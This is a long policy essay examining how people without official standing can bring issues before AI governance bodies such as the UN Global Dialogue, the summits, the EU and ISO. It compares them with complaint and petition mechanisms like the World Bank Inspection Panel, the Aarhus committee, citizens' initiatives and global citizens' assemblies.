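The statements in Geneva also differed on rights. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Organisations in some of those countries wanted rights to be prominent. In an April letter, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 32 groups told the co-chairs that meaningful participation is itself a human right. Several of the groups work in Bangladesh and one in The Gambia, both members of the bloc.

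The groups' letter shows that a delegation's priorities are not the only ones in its country. It doesn't prove that Bangladeshis rank rights above computing power, and the groups have no more of a mandate from Bangladeshis than Oxfam has from the world's poor. Poor or undemocratic states are not the only ones that leave out human rights. Japan's statement did too, while Uruguay's included them. A government represents its people's views well on some questions and poorly on others, and the Dialogue cannot tell which, because a submission from Dhaka cannot put anything on the agenda that the government would rather avoid.

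### What civil society asked for

Before the Dialogue met, the 32 organisations asked for a civil society liaison to work with the co-chairs, at least half of the speaking time for people outside government, and a format in which speakers could respond to each other. They also asked for reports on the written and spoken contributions "explaining how contributions were addressed". This last request comes very close to the third of the five tests, whether a body owes an answer.

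Five civil society coalitions jointly assessed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July. They praised the co-chairs and called the Dialogue an important start. Their main complaints were that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, that attention to human rights varied from theme to theme, and that participants had few chances to talk directly with governments. By that account, the April request for real exchange had achieved little.

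López had already accepted part of this. At the follow-up meeting on 8 July, she acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, women's groups and environmental groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers, and urged people to organise so that these groups would be represented next time. That leaves much of the organising to the people who were absent. Others at the meeting said they had never had a chance to engage, and described some of the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

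The coalitions asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas, to keep holding online and regional consultations, to give civil society a fair share of the plenary speaking slots, and to confirm speakers properly, without changing panels in the last two weeks before the meeting. They also wanted a way to contribute for people who could not attend, or who attended but never got to speak. On substance, they asked the co-chairs to write a precautionary approach into their summary and to call for bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, such as mass biometric surveillance.

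The co-chairs released the summary on 8 September, more than five weeks later. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas where they saw agreement emerging. AI holds promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks. Divides in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. Human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

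The areas of agreement cover some of the coalitions' concerns. One is devoted to human rights, and the last includes a call for stronger engagement with people outside government. But they contain nothing on women or Indigenous peoples, visas, direct exchange with governments, a precautionary approach or bans. Governments may not have agreed on these, in which case it was right to leave them out. Even so, the coalitions were not entitled to an explanation, because the resolution requires the co-chairs to write a summary but does not require anyone to reply to submissions.

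In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of the research group Digital Futures Lab credit the organisers with asking people how the Dialogue itself should work. This partly meets the fifth test, on changing the procedure, but they say it is unclear how far anyone will act on the suggestions. They want formal routes for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities. At present, in their view, that evidence goes into a process whose terms senior state officials largely set.

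This will become more pressing at the second session, because its co-chairs are to reach their common understandings through "intergovernmental consultations", "taking into account" what others contribute. So as the Dialogue moves towards producing something that governments might follow, governments will be the ones who agree on it. The timing does help outsiders in one respect, because the text does not exist yet and the UN opens a portal for submissions before each session. The General Assembly, where only states vote, may then decide on the Dialogue's future in its session that begins in September 2027.

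### The Scientific Panel

The data worker might have more success with scientists. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could review what is known about the health of workers who screen violent material. Its members serve in a personal capacity, independent of their governments, and anyone with the right expertise could apply to join.

Once in place, the Panel mostly directs its own work. It issues a yearly report and writes thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". Its members may consult outside experts informally, and its co-chairs appear before the General Assembly at most twice a year to hear views. The resolution gives the public no procedure for requesting a brief or learning why the Panel declined to write one.

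There is a good argument against letting petitioners steer a scientific panel. Well-funded ones would do so, and governments would then have an excuse to ignore the results. But the choice of what to study isn't purely scientific. Some participants at the July follow-up meeting thought the Panel's preliminary report put opportunities first and had too little on risks in particular places. The Panel could let anyone suggest subjects, publish the suggestions, and keep complete control over its findings.

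The Panel's choice of subjects may soon matter more. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for planning the next session. If they do, subjects the Panel has passed over could be harder to get into the Dialogue.

### Summits and testing institutes

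The AI summits have no permanent rules of access. Each host decides what the summit is about and whether to consult anyone, so an outsider who has learned how to reach one host must start again with the next.

Hosts of AI summits have sometimes asked the public for ideas. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, more than 10,000 people took part in an online consultation, where they could propose ideas and vote on other people's. India invited suggestions from the public in mid-2025, before its February 2026 summit in New Delhi. It then organised the preparations around three principles and seven working groups, which Indian and foreign officials led together. During the summit, civil society groups held their own discussions on AI governance in the city. A data worker's proposal could have reached the Indian organisers, but no rule required a working group to take it up or anyone to reply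 to her.

Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. Rémy Friedmann of the Swiss foreign ministry told the July follow-up meeting that the government wanted to involve people from the outset, and would do so by connecting existing communities instead of creating new ones. This approach is sensible and cheap, but it favours people who already belong to those communities.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which grew out of the summits, is even more closed. Its members decide among themselves what to test together, so an outsider's best hope is to influence one member at home. In 2024 the American member published draft guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of powerful models and took comments from anyone. The comments led to changes in the revised draft it issued the following January, although the American member had picked the subject.

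Kenya was a founding member of the network, so the data worker could at least approach the officials who represent Kenya there. Most countries are not members. At the July follow-up meeting, participants complained that Western countries dominate the safety institutes while most states lack the skills and money to take part. In most countries, then, even the government has little chance of bringing a matter to the network, let alone members of the public.

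### The Council of Europe and the EU

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is one of the few texts in this field with a clause about the public. Under Article 19, each state that joins must seek to ensure that important questions about AI get due consideration through public discussion and consultation with interested groups, "as appropriate". This duty applies only within each state's own borders. If Norway ratifies the convention, the clause could help a Norwegian who wants her government to hold a debate, but it wouldn't let her demand one at the Council of Europe itself.

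The convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, where representatives of the states that have joined discuss how the convention is working. The Conference may hold public hearings where appropriate. Only a party to the convention, the Conference or the Council's Committee of Ministers, made up of governments, can propose an amendment. A hearing would let affected people speak to those who can change the rules, which is more than the summits offer. But the states would decide whether to hold one and on what subject.

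The negotiations give some idea of how they might use that discretion. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part as observers. In early 2023, however, the states moved the drafting into a group that only governments could attend, reportedly because the United States did not want to show its negotiating positions to outsiders. Diplomats have a fair reason for privacy, since it is hard to compromise with an audience watching. Observers could still see the text between rounds of bargaining, comment in writing and speak in the full committee.

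The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account. Frontier models are a partial exception, because the European Commission supervises them and only companies that build products on top of them have the right to lodge a complaint with it. The data worker has no such right. A complaint must also concern a breach of the existing rules, so it wouldn't help someone who thinks the rules should cover data workers' pay.

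She might have had more influence while the EU was writing its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants, including academics and civil society groups, commented on successive drafts written by independent experts. Model developers also had separate meetings. The code still met the fourth test better than most AI texts, because participants saw drafts while the experts could still change them, and the experts did make changes.

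### The OECD and the G7

The OECD has had formal channels for outsiders since long before anyone wrote rules for AI. Recognised bodies for business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers take part in its work on digital policy. They can attend meetings, comment on drafts and suggest subjects, but member governments adopt the programme of work and make the decisions.

A Kenyan data workers' union would struggle to use this channel. The trade union body's affiliates are mostly federations in OECD countries, and Kenya isn't an OECD member. The union would have to persuade, say, a German federation to make its case. This might work, since unions have a tradition of helping one another across borders. But the union would then depend on a federation that represents other workers, some of whom may compete with Kenyan data workers for jobs.

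The G7 has nothing as permanent. While the G7 was drafting its code of conduct for AI developers, the European Commission ran a survey asking for comments on the draft principles, open from 13 to 20 October 2023. The G7 leaders published the finished code ten days later. People who already followed the process could reply within a week, but hardly anyone else would have heard of the survey in time.

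Since 2025, developers have been able to report publicly on how they follow the code by answering an OECD questionnaire. Journalists and campaigners can use the reports to embarrass companies that give thin answers. But the OECD and the G7 governments set the questions, and readers can't add their own, such as how a company treats its data workers.

### Standards committees

ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI has the most exact rules of any of these bodies. National standards bodies, other committees, international organisations with formal liaison status and a few others can propose a new standard, and the members then vote on whether to start work. Private individuals cannot, so the data worker would have to begin with the Kenya Bureau of Standards. Some national bodies make this easy. Britain's accepts proposals from anyone and lets anyone comment on drafts through its website.

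If her proposal got that far, it would enter a better procedure than the UN's. Members raise objections to a draft clause by clause, and the committee has to record its decision on each comment while it can still change the text. Members review every published standard at least once every five years. These committees therefore pass the tests on answers and on changing the rule, which the more public bodies mostly fail.

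The benefits go to members, though. The committee replies to the national body that submitted the comment, so the person who had the idea may never see the reply. Taking part also requires money and years of attention. An AI company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, but someone paid by the task loses income at every meeting she attends. Just reading an ISO standard on AI can cost well over 100 Swiss francs.

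Europe has partly corrected this imbalance. EU law requires European standards organisations to encourage and help consumer, environmental and trade union groups to take part, and the EU pays towards their costs. These groups can argue for changes in committee but don't have the vote that national bodies have. The elected European Parliament can also formally object to a European standard that fails to meet the law's requirements, while no elected body has a comparable power over ISO.

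### The case for these bodies

Defenders of the UN Dialogue can fairly point out that it has met only once. The UN called the Dialogue's July meeting a first step, and more than 500 of the submissions asked for the process to continue. A body that has existed for a year may begin to reply to people regularly, and adding a duty to an existing forum is easier than creating a new one. Tammsaar said at the July follow-up meeting that the organisers had tried to pay for people who could not afford to travel. Two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and the Slovak foreign ministry had contributed money or help in kind.

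The Dialogue is also open to people whom earlier forums left out. Aneja and Gupta note that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. In a statement to the co-chairs, Hickock, Kakkar and colleagues argued that the Dialogue is better placed than other global forums to involve people outside government, since many of those forums are mainly for states. The Center on International Cooperation makes a similar case for the Dialogue's universality, because the UN can bring all countries together on formally equal terms.

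There is a case for the Dialogue's lack of power. The UN says it is "not a negotiating forum" by design, so that every country can take part on an equal footing. In a negotiation, a delegation of two could face a delegation of forty with lawyers. Governments may also be more willing to let outsiders into the room when the talks don't commit anyone, and the Council of Europe's use of a closed group to draft binding rules suggests the same. But the United States stayed away from Geneva, as Aneja and Gupta point out, and an open discussion without the country that hosts most of the leading developers has limited influence on what those developers do.

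The best practical reason for letting co-chairs choose the subjects is lack of time. Giving each of the Dialogue's 1,532 submissions ten minutes would have taken about 255 hours, and the Dialogue lasted two days. But the co-chairs could choose under published rules, for example by reserving one session for matters that affected people have raised and briefly explaining why they picked those. There would be little downside, since the forum cannot bind anyone, and the data worker would have received an answer, even if the answer was no.

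Some of the bodies below pass a test for their own members but fail it for the public. The results in the table are for affected people who hold no office.

| Body | Who may bring a matter? | Must the body discuss it? | Does it owe an answer? | Can the rule still change? | Can the same people change the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, in writing; only organisations can attend | No, the co-chairs choose | No | Yes, until governments agree the 2027 text | They can suggest changes; the General Assembly decides |
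| UN Scientific Panel | No formal route | No, the Panel chooses | No | Yes, in the next yearly report | No |
| AI summits | Only if the host consults | No, the host chooses | No | Until governments settle the declaration | No, each host starts afresh |
| Network of AI institutes | No, though some institutes consult at home | No | No | Yes, as methods develop | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Only at home, or at a hearing if the states hold one | No | No | Only if the states amend it | No |
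| EU AI Act | Yes, for a suspected breach; for general-purpose models, companies that build on them | An authority must take the complaint into account | No fixed reply | Not through a complaint | No |
| OECD | Only through recognised groups | No, governments choose | No | Yes, while governments are drafting | No |
| G7 code | Only if a government consults | No | No | For one week in 2023 | No |
| ISO and IEC committee | Only through a national body or liaison organisation | Members vote on whether to start work | Yes, to the member that commented | Yes, at the draft stage and at each review | No |

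## Where else can people without a vote put a matter on an official agenda?

No AI body would have to take up the data worker's request for rules on pay and conditions. Institutions in other fields give outsiders stronger rights, and some have done so for long enough that there is a record of who used those rights and what happened.

An outsider may have a right to complain that someone broke an existing rule, or a right to propose a new one. The villagers beside the data centre could complain if the scheme's charter protected groundwater and the committee had ignored that protection. The data worker needs a right to propose, because no international rule on AI mentions her pay.

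### Two people against a lender

The World Bank lends governments money for dams, roads and other projects, some of which have driven people off their land. In 1993, after a long campaign against dams on India's Narmada river, the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel. Its three members investigate complaints and report to the board, not to the Bank's managers. According to *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the Bank, the panel was the first formal and independent way for affected people to hold an international financial institution to account.

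Any two people with a shared concern can file a request with the World Bank's Inspection Panel if they are in the country where a Bank-financed project is located and believe the project has harmed them or probably will. Under the Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), they can write in their own language, need no special form, and can keep their names confidential. They must first have raised the matter with the Bank's staff.

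The Panel has 15 business days to decide whether to register the request. Once it does, the Bank's managers must answer within 21 business days, and the Panel then has another 21 to recommend for or against an investigation, usually after visiting the area. If it recommends one, the board authorises it without judging the merits, and may discuss only whether the request meets the technical conditions. The Bank then offers mediation to the complainants and their government. If they decline or fail to agree, the Panel investigates, which it aims to do within six months. The managers then have six weeks to propose an action plan, on which they must consult the people affected, and the board decides whether to approve it. Without mediation or delays, these steps take about thirteen months.

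In Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, law professors who helped to establish the Inspection Panel, counted 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries. By its 25th anniversary, the Panel had received 128 complaints and investigated 36 (28%), according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. The caseload is still small. The Panel handled eight new requests and registered six in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

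The share of complaints investigated is an imperfect measure of success, because managers sometimes fix a problem before the Panel needs to investigate, and an investigation may change little. An investigation can also take years to have any effect. In September 2021, the Panel registered a complaint about a coastal project in Togo. The Bank was still carrying out the action plan in March 2026, according to the World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026).

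Another case went faster. On 20 June 2023 two people, who kept their names confidential for fear of retaliation, filed a request about a $150 million tourism project in southern Tanzania. They alleged that rangers had attacked and evicted people around Ruaha National Park. The Inspection Panel lists the Oakland Institute, a US non-governmental organisation, as their adviser. The Bank suspended payments in April 2024, and the project ended ahead of schedule that November. The Panel found that the Bank had broken its own policies, and in April 2025, almost 22 months after the request, the board approved an action plan.

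The Panel doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Oakland Institute was also campaigning publicly. But two unelected people obliged a bank owned by 189 governments to answer them, investigate itself and publish the result. The evictions had already happened by then, and the Panel has no authority to delay or stop a project, even during an investigation.

The Panel also considers only whether the Bank broke its own policies, so people who think a policy is too weak have no case. People across the border from a project can't file a request either, however much it affects them. If the Bank had lent money for the data centre, the villagers could file a request, but the people in the neighbouring country who draw on the same groundwater could not.

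In June 2026 the Bank's boards decided to merge the Panel with two other complaints bodies. Bradlow and Hunter had urged them to keep investigation separate from mediation and to put a three-member panel in charge of investigations, arguing that three people can resist pressure better than one. The boards instead chose a single body under one director general. According to the World Bank (2026), the new body will report to the boards, not to managers, and the boards have promised that the new rules will not be weaker than the old ones. Existing rules and cases continue in the meantime.

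The boards had consulted the public several times. But the Bretton Woods Project objects that they released the task force's final report only after voting, so the groups that help people complain could not check what had changed since the draft. More than 50 organisations have asked for a real part in choosing the new head. People can comment on this procedure, but they can't make the boards discuss changing it.

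The boards also have the last word on complaints. In *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (TriplePundit, September 2026), Stephanie Amoako and Megan Pearson wrote that the board had just overruled the office that handles complaints about the Bank's lending to companies, a decision they called unprecedented. A body that depends on its board's goodwill can lose influence without any change to its rules.

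### Anyone can complain under the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, gives people the right to get environmental information, take part in environmental decisions, and go to court over them. More than forty countries, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, have joined it, as has the EU. Anyone of any nationality can complain to its Compliance Committee that a member has broken the treaty, even if the breach didn't harm them.

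The committee's nine members serve in a personal capacity, according to Clement's *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*. Nearly all cases come from the public, though governments can bring them too. If the committee accepts a complaint, the government concerned has up to five months to reply. The committee usually holds a hearing, then publishes findings and recommendations. These go to the Meeting of the Parties, a conference of all member governments held every few years, which in practice decides by consensus.

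The committee has received around 200 complaints from the public since 2004. A success rate would mean little, because a finding that a government broke the treaty comes only halfway through the process.

In 2008 the environmental law charity ClientEarth complained to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee that EU law made it almost impossible for citizens and campaign groups to challenge decisions by EU institutions in court. The committee's final findings, in 2017, went against the EU. When the convention's member governments met that year, the EU would not endorse the findings, and the governments postponed the decision for four years. The EU changed its law in October 2021, shortly before the next meeting. Campaign groups can now ask EU institutions to review a wider range of decisions. So can any 4,000 people living across at least five member states, with at least 250 from each,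 whether or not they are EU citizens.

A complaint by one charity helped to change the law of 27 countries and gave new rights to some people who have no vote there, but this took almost thirteen years. The EU has since resisted other findings against it. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, says that the EU again failed to endorse findings fully in 2021 and was in breach in two further cases. Before the governments' eighth meeting, a paper from the Council of the EU proposed postponing decisions on some findings because the governments had too little time to prepare.

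### A million signatures

Since 2012, the European Citizens' Initiative has let citizens formally ask the European Commission, which drafts almost all EU laws, for a new law. Seven organisers from seven member states register their idea and then have a year to collect a million signatures, with a minimum number in at least seven countries (European Citizens' Initiative Forum, *European Citizens’ Initiative*, 2026). If they succeed, they meet the Commission and present their case at a public hearing in the European Parliament. The Commission must then say within six months what it will do and why.

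Only EU citizens can sign. A Kenyan who has lived in Lisbon for twenty years cannot sign, and neither can a stateless person born there.

By mid-October 2026 the Commission had registered 128 initiatives, some of which were still collecting signatures, according to citizens-initiative.eu's *Ongoing ECIs*. By February, 14 had succeeded, or about one in nine, with a total of 17,791,485 signatures. One country supplied 28% of these, although even Germany, the most populous member state, has only about 19% of the EU's population. Without the requirement for a minimum number of signatures in seven countries, an initiative could succeed with the support of one well-organised country.

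The Commission formally replies to initiatives that succeed at this stage. It had answered 12 by March 2026 (European Commission, 2026), and that summer it answered the fourteenth, which was about publishers shutting down video games that people had paid for. Alberto Alemanno, a professor who founded the campaign group The Good Lobby, called the European Citizens' Initiative "potentially revolutionary" but "little known and underused" (Euronews, 2025).

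Right2Water, the first initiative to succeed, is a fair example of what can follow from a Commission reply. Public-service trade unions registered it in 2012 to have EU law recognise water and sanitation as a human right and to keep water services out of market liberalisation. They collected about 1.66 million valid signatures. The Commission replied in March 2014 but proposed neither. In 2018 it did propose stronger rules on drinking water, which became law in December 2020, more than eight years after registration. The rules require governments to improve access to water for vulnerable and marginalised people, many of whom could not have signed the initiative.

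Other initiatives have achieved less. The Minority SafePack initiative, which sought more protection for minority languages and cultures, also passed a million signatures. The Commission declined to propose new laws, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld its decision, according to *A heavy blow to direct democracy* by the European Free Alliance, a party that had backed the campaign. The Commission must therefore give organisers its reasons, but it does not have to propose a law.

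### How many signatures would the world need?

Campaigners want a citizens' initiative at the UN, but the UN has not adopted one. In the version Democracy International describes, ten organisers from five regions would register a proposal and have 18 months to collect five million signatures. The General Assembly or the Security Council would then have to put it on the agenda and draft a resolution on the subject. More than 300 organisations back the campaign, according to Democracy International's *UN World Citizens' Initiative*. *Global Participatory Democracy Through a UN World Citizens' Initiative*, a law article on the idea's feasibility, notes that in 2021 the final report of the UN's 75th-anniversary consultation recommended a "citizen proposal initiative" or another permanent consultation tool.

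The EU asks for one million signatures from about 450 million residents, or 0.22%. The same share of the world's 8.2 billion people is about 18 million. International Democracy Watch used the same method on 2017 populations and got 15 million. It suggested something like 100 million for a proposal to the Security Council. The campaign's threshold of five million is 0.06% of the world's population, between a quarter and a third of the EU's share.

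| Threshold | Signatures | Share of everyone | Share of people online |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Citizens' Initiative | 1 million | 0.22% of the EU | Slightly higher, as most EU residents are online |
| The EU's share applied to the world | 18 million | 0.22% of the world | 0.30% |
| Proposed UN World Citizens' Initiative | 5 million | 0.06% of the world | 0.08% |

The last column matters because, by the ITU's estimate, about 2.2 billion people (27% of humanity) were offline in 2025, nearly all of them in low- and middle-income countries. A campaign could collect five million signatures online and claim worldwide support without reaching any of them. Raising the threshold to 18 million would make this worse by favouring organisers who already have a huge online following.

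Offline people's share of five million signatures would be about 1.3 million. Collecting these on paper at 20 an hour would take 67,000 hours, or about 22 people working full-time for the 18 months. If the total were 18 million, collecting the offline share would take nearly 80 people. A campaign backed by a foundation could afford either, though travel and checking could cost more than collecting. Many offline people also have no identity document to check.

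The campaign tries to prevent lopsided support by requiring signatures from at least 0.5% of the population in each of ten countries, spread across the same regions as the organisers. This rule is weaker than it sounds because ten small countries, such as Cabo Verde, Bhutan, Barbados and Iceland, with perhaps five million people between them, could satisfy it. Organisers would need about 25,000 signatures there and could collect almost all the rest in one large, rich country. A better rule might require a tenth of all signatures to come from countries where fewer than half the people are online.

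Even a perfect signature rule would be of little use to the data workers. If every member of the Kenyan union and the Philippine freelancers' group signed, there would be 10,800 signatures, about a five-hundredth of the lower threshold. A small group with a serious grievance will always have too few. The Inspection Panel needs only two people because it considers whether they may have suffered harm, not how many people support them. A body that wants to hear both widely supported proposals and small groups' grievances needs a signature route and a complaint route.

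### Brussels lets non-citizens propose a subject

Only Belgians can vote for the parliament of the Brussels region, though more than a third of the region's residents are not Belgian. In December 2019 the parliament changed its rules of procedure to allow deliberative committees, in which members of parliament discuss one subject with a larger number of residents chosen by lottery. Any resident aged 16 or over, of any nationality, can propose a subject.

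A proposal needs 1,000 signatures, about 0.08% of the region's population, which is slightly above the UN campaign's share. The parliament's senior members check whether it is admissible and decide whether to take it up. If they do, the committee hears experts and drafts recommendations, and the residents and politicians vote on them separately. A politician who rejects a recommendation has to explain why, and the parliament must later report publicly on what it did with each one.

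In November 2025 the parliament accepted two proposals as valid, one on keeping the city clean and one on mobility. *Brussels Parliament Approves Citizens’ Panels on Cleanliness and Mobility*, by G1000, a Belgian organisation that promotes citizen deliberation, reported that each would get its own panel. But the parliament then took up only cleanliness, and planned a committee for early 2026. The Brussels Times' *Parliament will ask citizens to examine how to clean up Brussels* (2026) reported that Brussels had no full government or budget at the time, and that residents had already discussed mobility in earlier panels.

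These are respectable reasons, but the mobility proposal met every condition and still got no committee, so half the valid proposals failed in that round. The signatures got the proposal considered by politicians, who could still reject it. That is far more than an election offers residents who are not Belgian, and the petitioners, not the parliament, chose the subject.

### Seats for those who go hungry

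The Committee on World Food Security, a UN committee of governments that meets in Rome, lets outsiders take part while it writes its texts. Governments reformed it in 2009, after a sharp rise in food prices, and decided to give a particular voice to the people most affected by hunger. The Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism (CSIPM), founded in 2010, organises them. It has groups for small farmers, fishers, farm workers, landless people and others, and chooses its own speakers. CSIPM says it has no formal members and that any civil society organisation that works on food can join.

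In the Committee on World Food Security, non-governmental participants help prepare agendas, speak in the plenary and submit formal proposals, according to a presentation by the committee, but only governments decide. The Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism, by its own count, brought more than 130 delegates from 98 organisations in 38 countries to the committee's yearly session in October 2026 (CSIPM, 2026). Its successes are harder to count because governments agree each text by consensus, and a text can contain a little of everybody's proposals.

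Through the mechanism, civil society groups helped shape voluntary guidelines on who controls land, fisheries and forests, which the committee adopted in May 2012 after a long negotiation. The groups had run their own consultations beforehand and took part in the negotiations alongside governments. They got a text that asks states to recognise customary land rights, including unwritten ones, but governments refused to include water. The groups did not choose the subject, though, because the UN's food agency had started the work.

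People without a vote have more chance to choose subjects when the UN Committee on World Food Security plans its multi-year programme. In its submission on the programme for 2024 to 2027, CSIPM (2023) asked for work on transforming food systems. Governments had to agree before any of this work could go ahead.

Small farmers can bring a concern to the UN Committee on World Food Security without persuading their government to take it up, but they need an organisation to represent them in the Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism (CSIPM). Companies and philanthropic foundations have their own mechanisms. CSIPM took part in the committee's 2026 high-level forum on AI, digitalisation and data governance, so small farmers who worry about AI already have better access to a UN committee than most other people do.

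### How the five procedures compare

Each of these procedures does better than the UN Dialogue on at least one of the five tests, but none passes all five. The answers below apply to people who hold no office.

| Procedure | Who may bring a matter? | Must the body discuss it? | Does it owe an answer? | Can the rule still change? | Can the same people change the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
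| World Bank Inspection Panel | Any two affected people in the project's country | Yes, if the Panel registers the request | Yes, within 21 business days of registration | The project can; the Bank's policies can't | They can comment; the boards decide |
| Aarhus committee | Anyone | Yes, if the complaint is admissible | Yes, from the government and the committee | Yes, but often years later | Campaign groups can nominate committee members |
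| European Citizens' Initiative | A million EU citizens | Yes, the Commission and a hearing in Parliament | Yes, within six months | Yes, if the Commission proposes a law | No |
| Brussels committees | 1,000 residents of any nationality | No, politicians choose among valid proposals | Yes, once a committee has made recommendations | Yes | No |
| World food committee | Civil society organisations that work on food | No, governments agree the agenda | No | Yes, during drafting | They run their own mechanism, but not the committee |

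The Panel and the Aarhus committee let in the fewest people or the most, depending on how one counts. Both give firm answers but hear only complaints. The other three hear proposals and leave more to politicians. This is probably because governments find it easier to let outsiders judge whether they kept a promise than to let them decide what governments discuss next.

### What bodies for frontier AI could copy

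Some features need only a decision by the body concerned. The Inspection Panel accepts online requests in 16 languages, according to its *News*, and it protects complainants' names. The UN Dialogue could do both for written submissions. It could also publish a deadline for each step, as the Panel does. Brussels let foreigners propose subjects by changing only its parliament's rules of procedure, and the General Assembly could likewise amend the Dialogue's terms by resolution.

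Another feature worth copying is that someone other than the decision-maker checks whether a matter is admissible. The Panel's three members decide whether to register a request, and managers who would prefer to ignore it have no say. In the Dialogue, by contrast, the co-chairs who choose the subjects also decide which submissions to reflect. A small independent office could forward a few submissions each year and publicly explain its choices.

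The Panel's influence is harder to reproduce because it rests on money. The Bank can suspend a loan, as it did in Tanzania, so a borrower that wants the next loan has a reason to cooperate. The Bank also has detailed written policies, so a complainant can point to the one it broke. A pledge such as the Paris Call has neither funding to withhold nor detailed rules. A compute-sharing scheme like the one that approved the village's data centre would be a better place to try a similar panel, since its members could withhold chips from a site that broke the rules. The Bank's arm for lending to companies has invested in African data centres, and people living near them can already complain to its ombudsman.

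The Aarhus committee exists because a treaty gave people rights and told governments to set up a way to check compliance. The treaty allowed for "the option of considering communications from members of the public", and the governments adopted that option at their first meeting. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has no such clause, and its duty to consult the public is worded so loosely that it would be hard to break. Governments would need an amendment or a new agreement to add both the right and the committee. They could follow the Aarhus model, which already works and which most of the Council's members accept for environmental matters.

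A right to propose depends on somebody being able to act on the proposal. The European Citizens' Initiative works, when it does, because the Commission can draft a law and an elected parliament can help pass it. No global institutions can do the same, so if five million people petitioned the UN about frontier AI, they would get a debate and a non-binding resolution. They might still prefer that to sending the Dialogue a submission it can ignore.

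The EU can make rules that reach companies outside Europe. Seven Europeans could register an initiative to make AI developers check working conditions at the firms that label their data, including those in Nairobi. If a million people signed, the Commission would have to answer. A data worker in Nairobi could help write the proposal and speak about it in Brussels, but she could not sign it.

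## Can citizens' assemblies give the world's publics a way in?

The data worker in Nairobi can't sign a European petition, but she could be picked for a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose an assembly's members by lottery to resemble a population, and the members learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Ireland used the method to break a political deadlock over same-sex marriage and abortion. France's climate assembly made 149 proposals, several of which are now law, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026).

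Both countries had a government that could act on the results and voters who could punish it for ignoring them. Neither exists at the global level, but organisers have now held two assemblies on climate change with members from around the world. These are the best evidence there is on how an assembly on AI might go.

### From a point on the map to a video call

The more recent assembly, on food and climate, had 105 members and met online from 17 January to 14 March 2026. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes how the organisers found the members. In September 2025 an algorithm used a NASA database to pick random points on a world map, with points more likely to land where more people live. The organisers capped the number of members from any one country or UN region, required members from at least 60 countries, and gave slightly more places to countries very exposed to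 climate change.

At each point, a regional team looked for a community organisation that local people trusted. This organisation, the community host, recruited five to ten candidates. In January a second algorithm chose one person per point from these roughly 500 to 1,000 candidates, so that the whole group would resemble the world's population in gender, age and education.

This method needs no electoral roll or other list of names, which helps stateless people and informal workers because a community host can recruit a neighbour who has no papers. But the draw is random only down to the point on the map. After that, who gets recruited depends on whom the host knows. A farming charity will probably find people who already worry about the rain, and the second algorithm can't correct for that if nobody recorded it.

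Each member had a single host who arranged translation and practical help throughout. The organisers paid members for their time, which matters to anyone who loses income by attending. Members met in working groups that suited their time zones. Each group had a facilitator and a note-taker, and the organisers passed ideas between groups. There were 14 three-hour sessions. In the early sessions, members described their own experience and heard from experts on climate, diet and farming. Then they used scenarios to agree on goals. Finally, they worked through the trade-offs, including who would lose from each change, and drafted recommendations.

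Most of the costs of running such an assembly rise with each extra member. If all 105 members needed their own interpreter for 42 hours, the 4,410 hours of interpreting would cost about $110,000 at $25 an hour, not counting pay for members, hosts, facilitators and experts. For 1,000 members, interpreting would cost just over $1 million. Meeting in person costs far more. France's climate assembly cost more than €5 million, though its 150 members all lived in one country and mostly spoke one language.

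According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, the organisers also stay small because they want a good discussion more than mass participation, and about 100 people can have one.

### Who is missing from a sample of 100?

An assembly of 100 people is too small to include most countries. If a lottery draws members purely at random from the world's 8.2 billion people, each draw has a 99.878% chance of missing a country of 10 million. The chance that all 100 draws miss it is 0.99878^100, or about 89%. With 1,000 members, the chance is still about 30%.

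| Group | Chance of no member among 100 | Chance of no member among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The 4.4 million stateless people on record | 95% | 58% |
| A country of 10 million | 89% | 30% |
| Kenya, with about 57 million | 50% | 0.1% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the country of 10 million, the assembly would need about 2,450 members.

Quotas help a little. The 2026 rules guaranteed members from 60 countries, but about 130 of the UN's 193 member states still had none. If the organisers had instead drawn one member from each state, someone in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would have been well over 100,000 times as likely to get a seat as someone in India.

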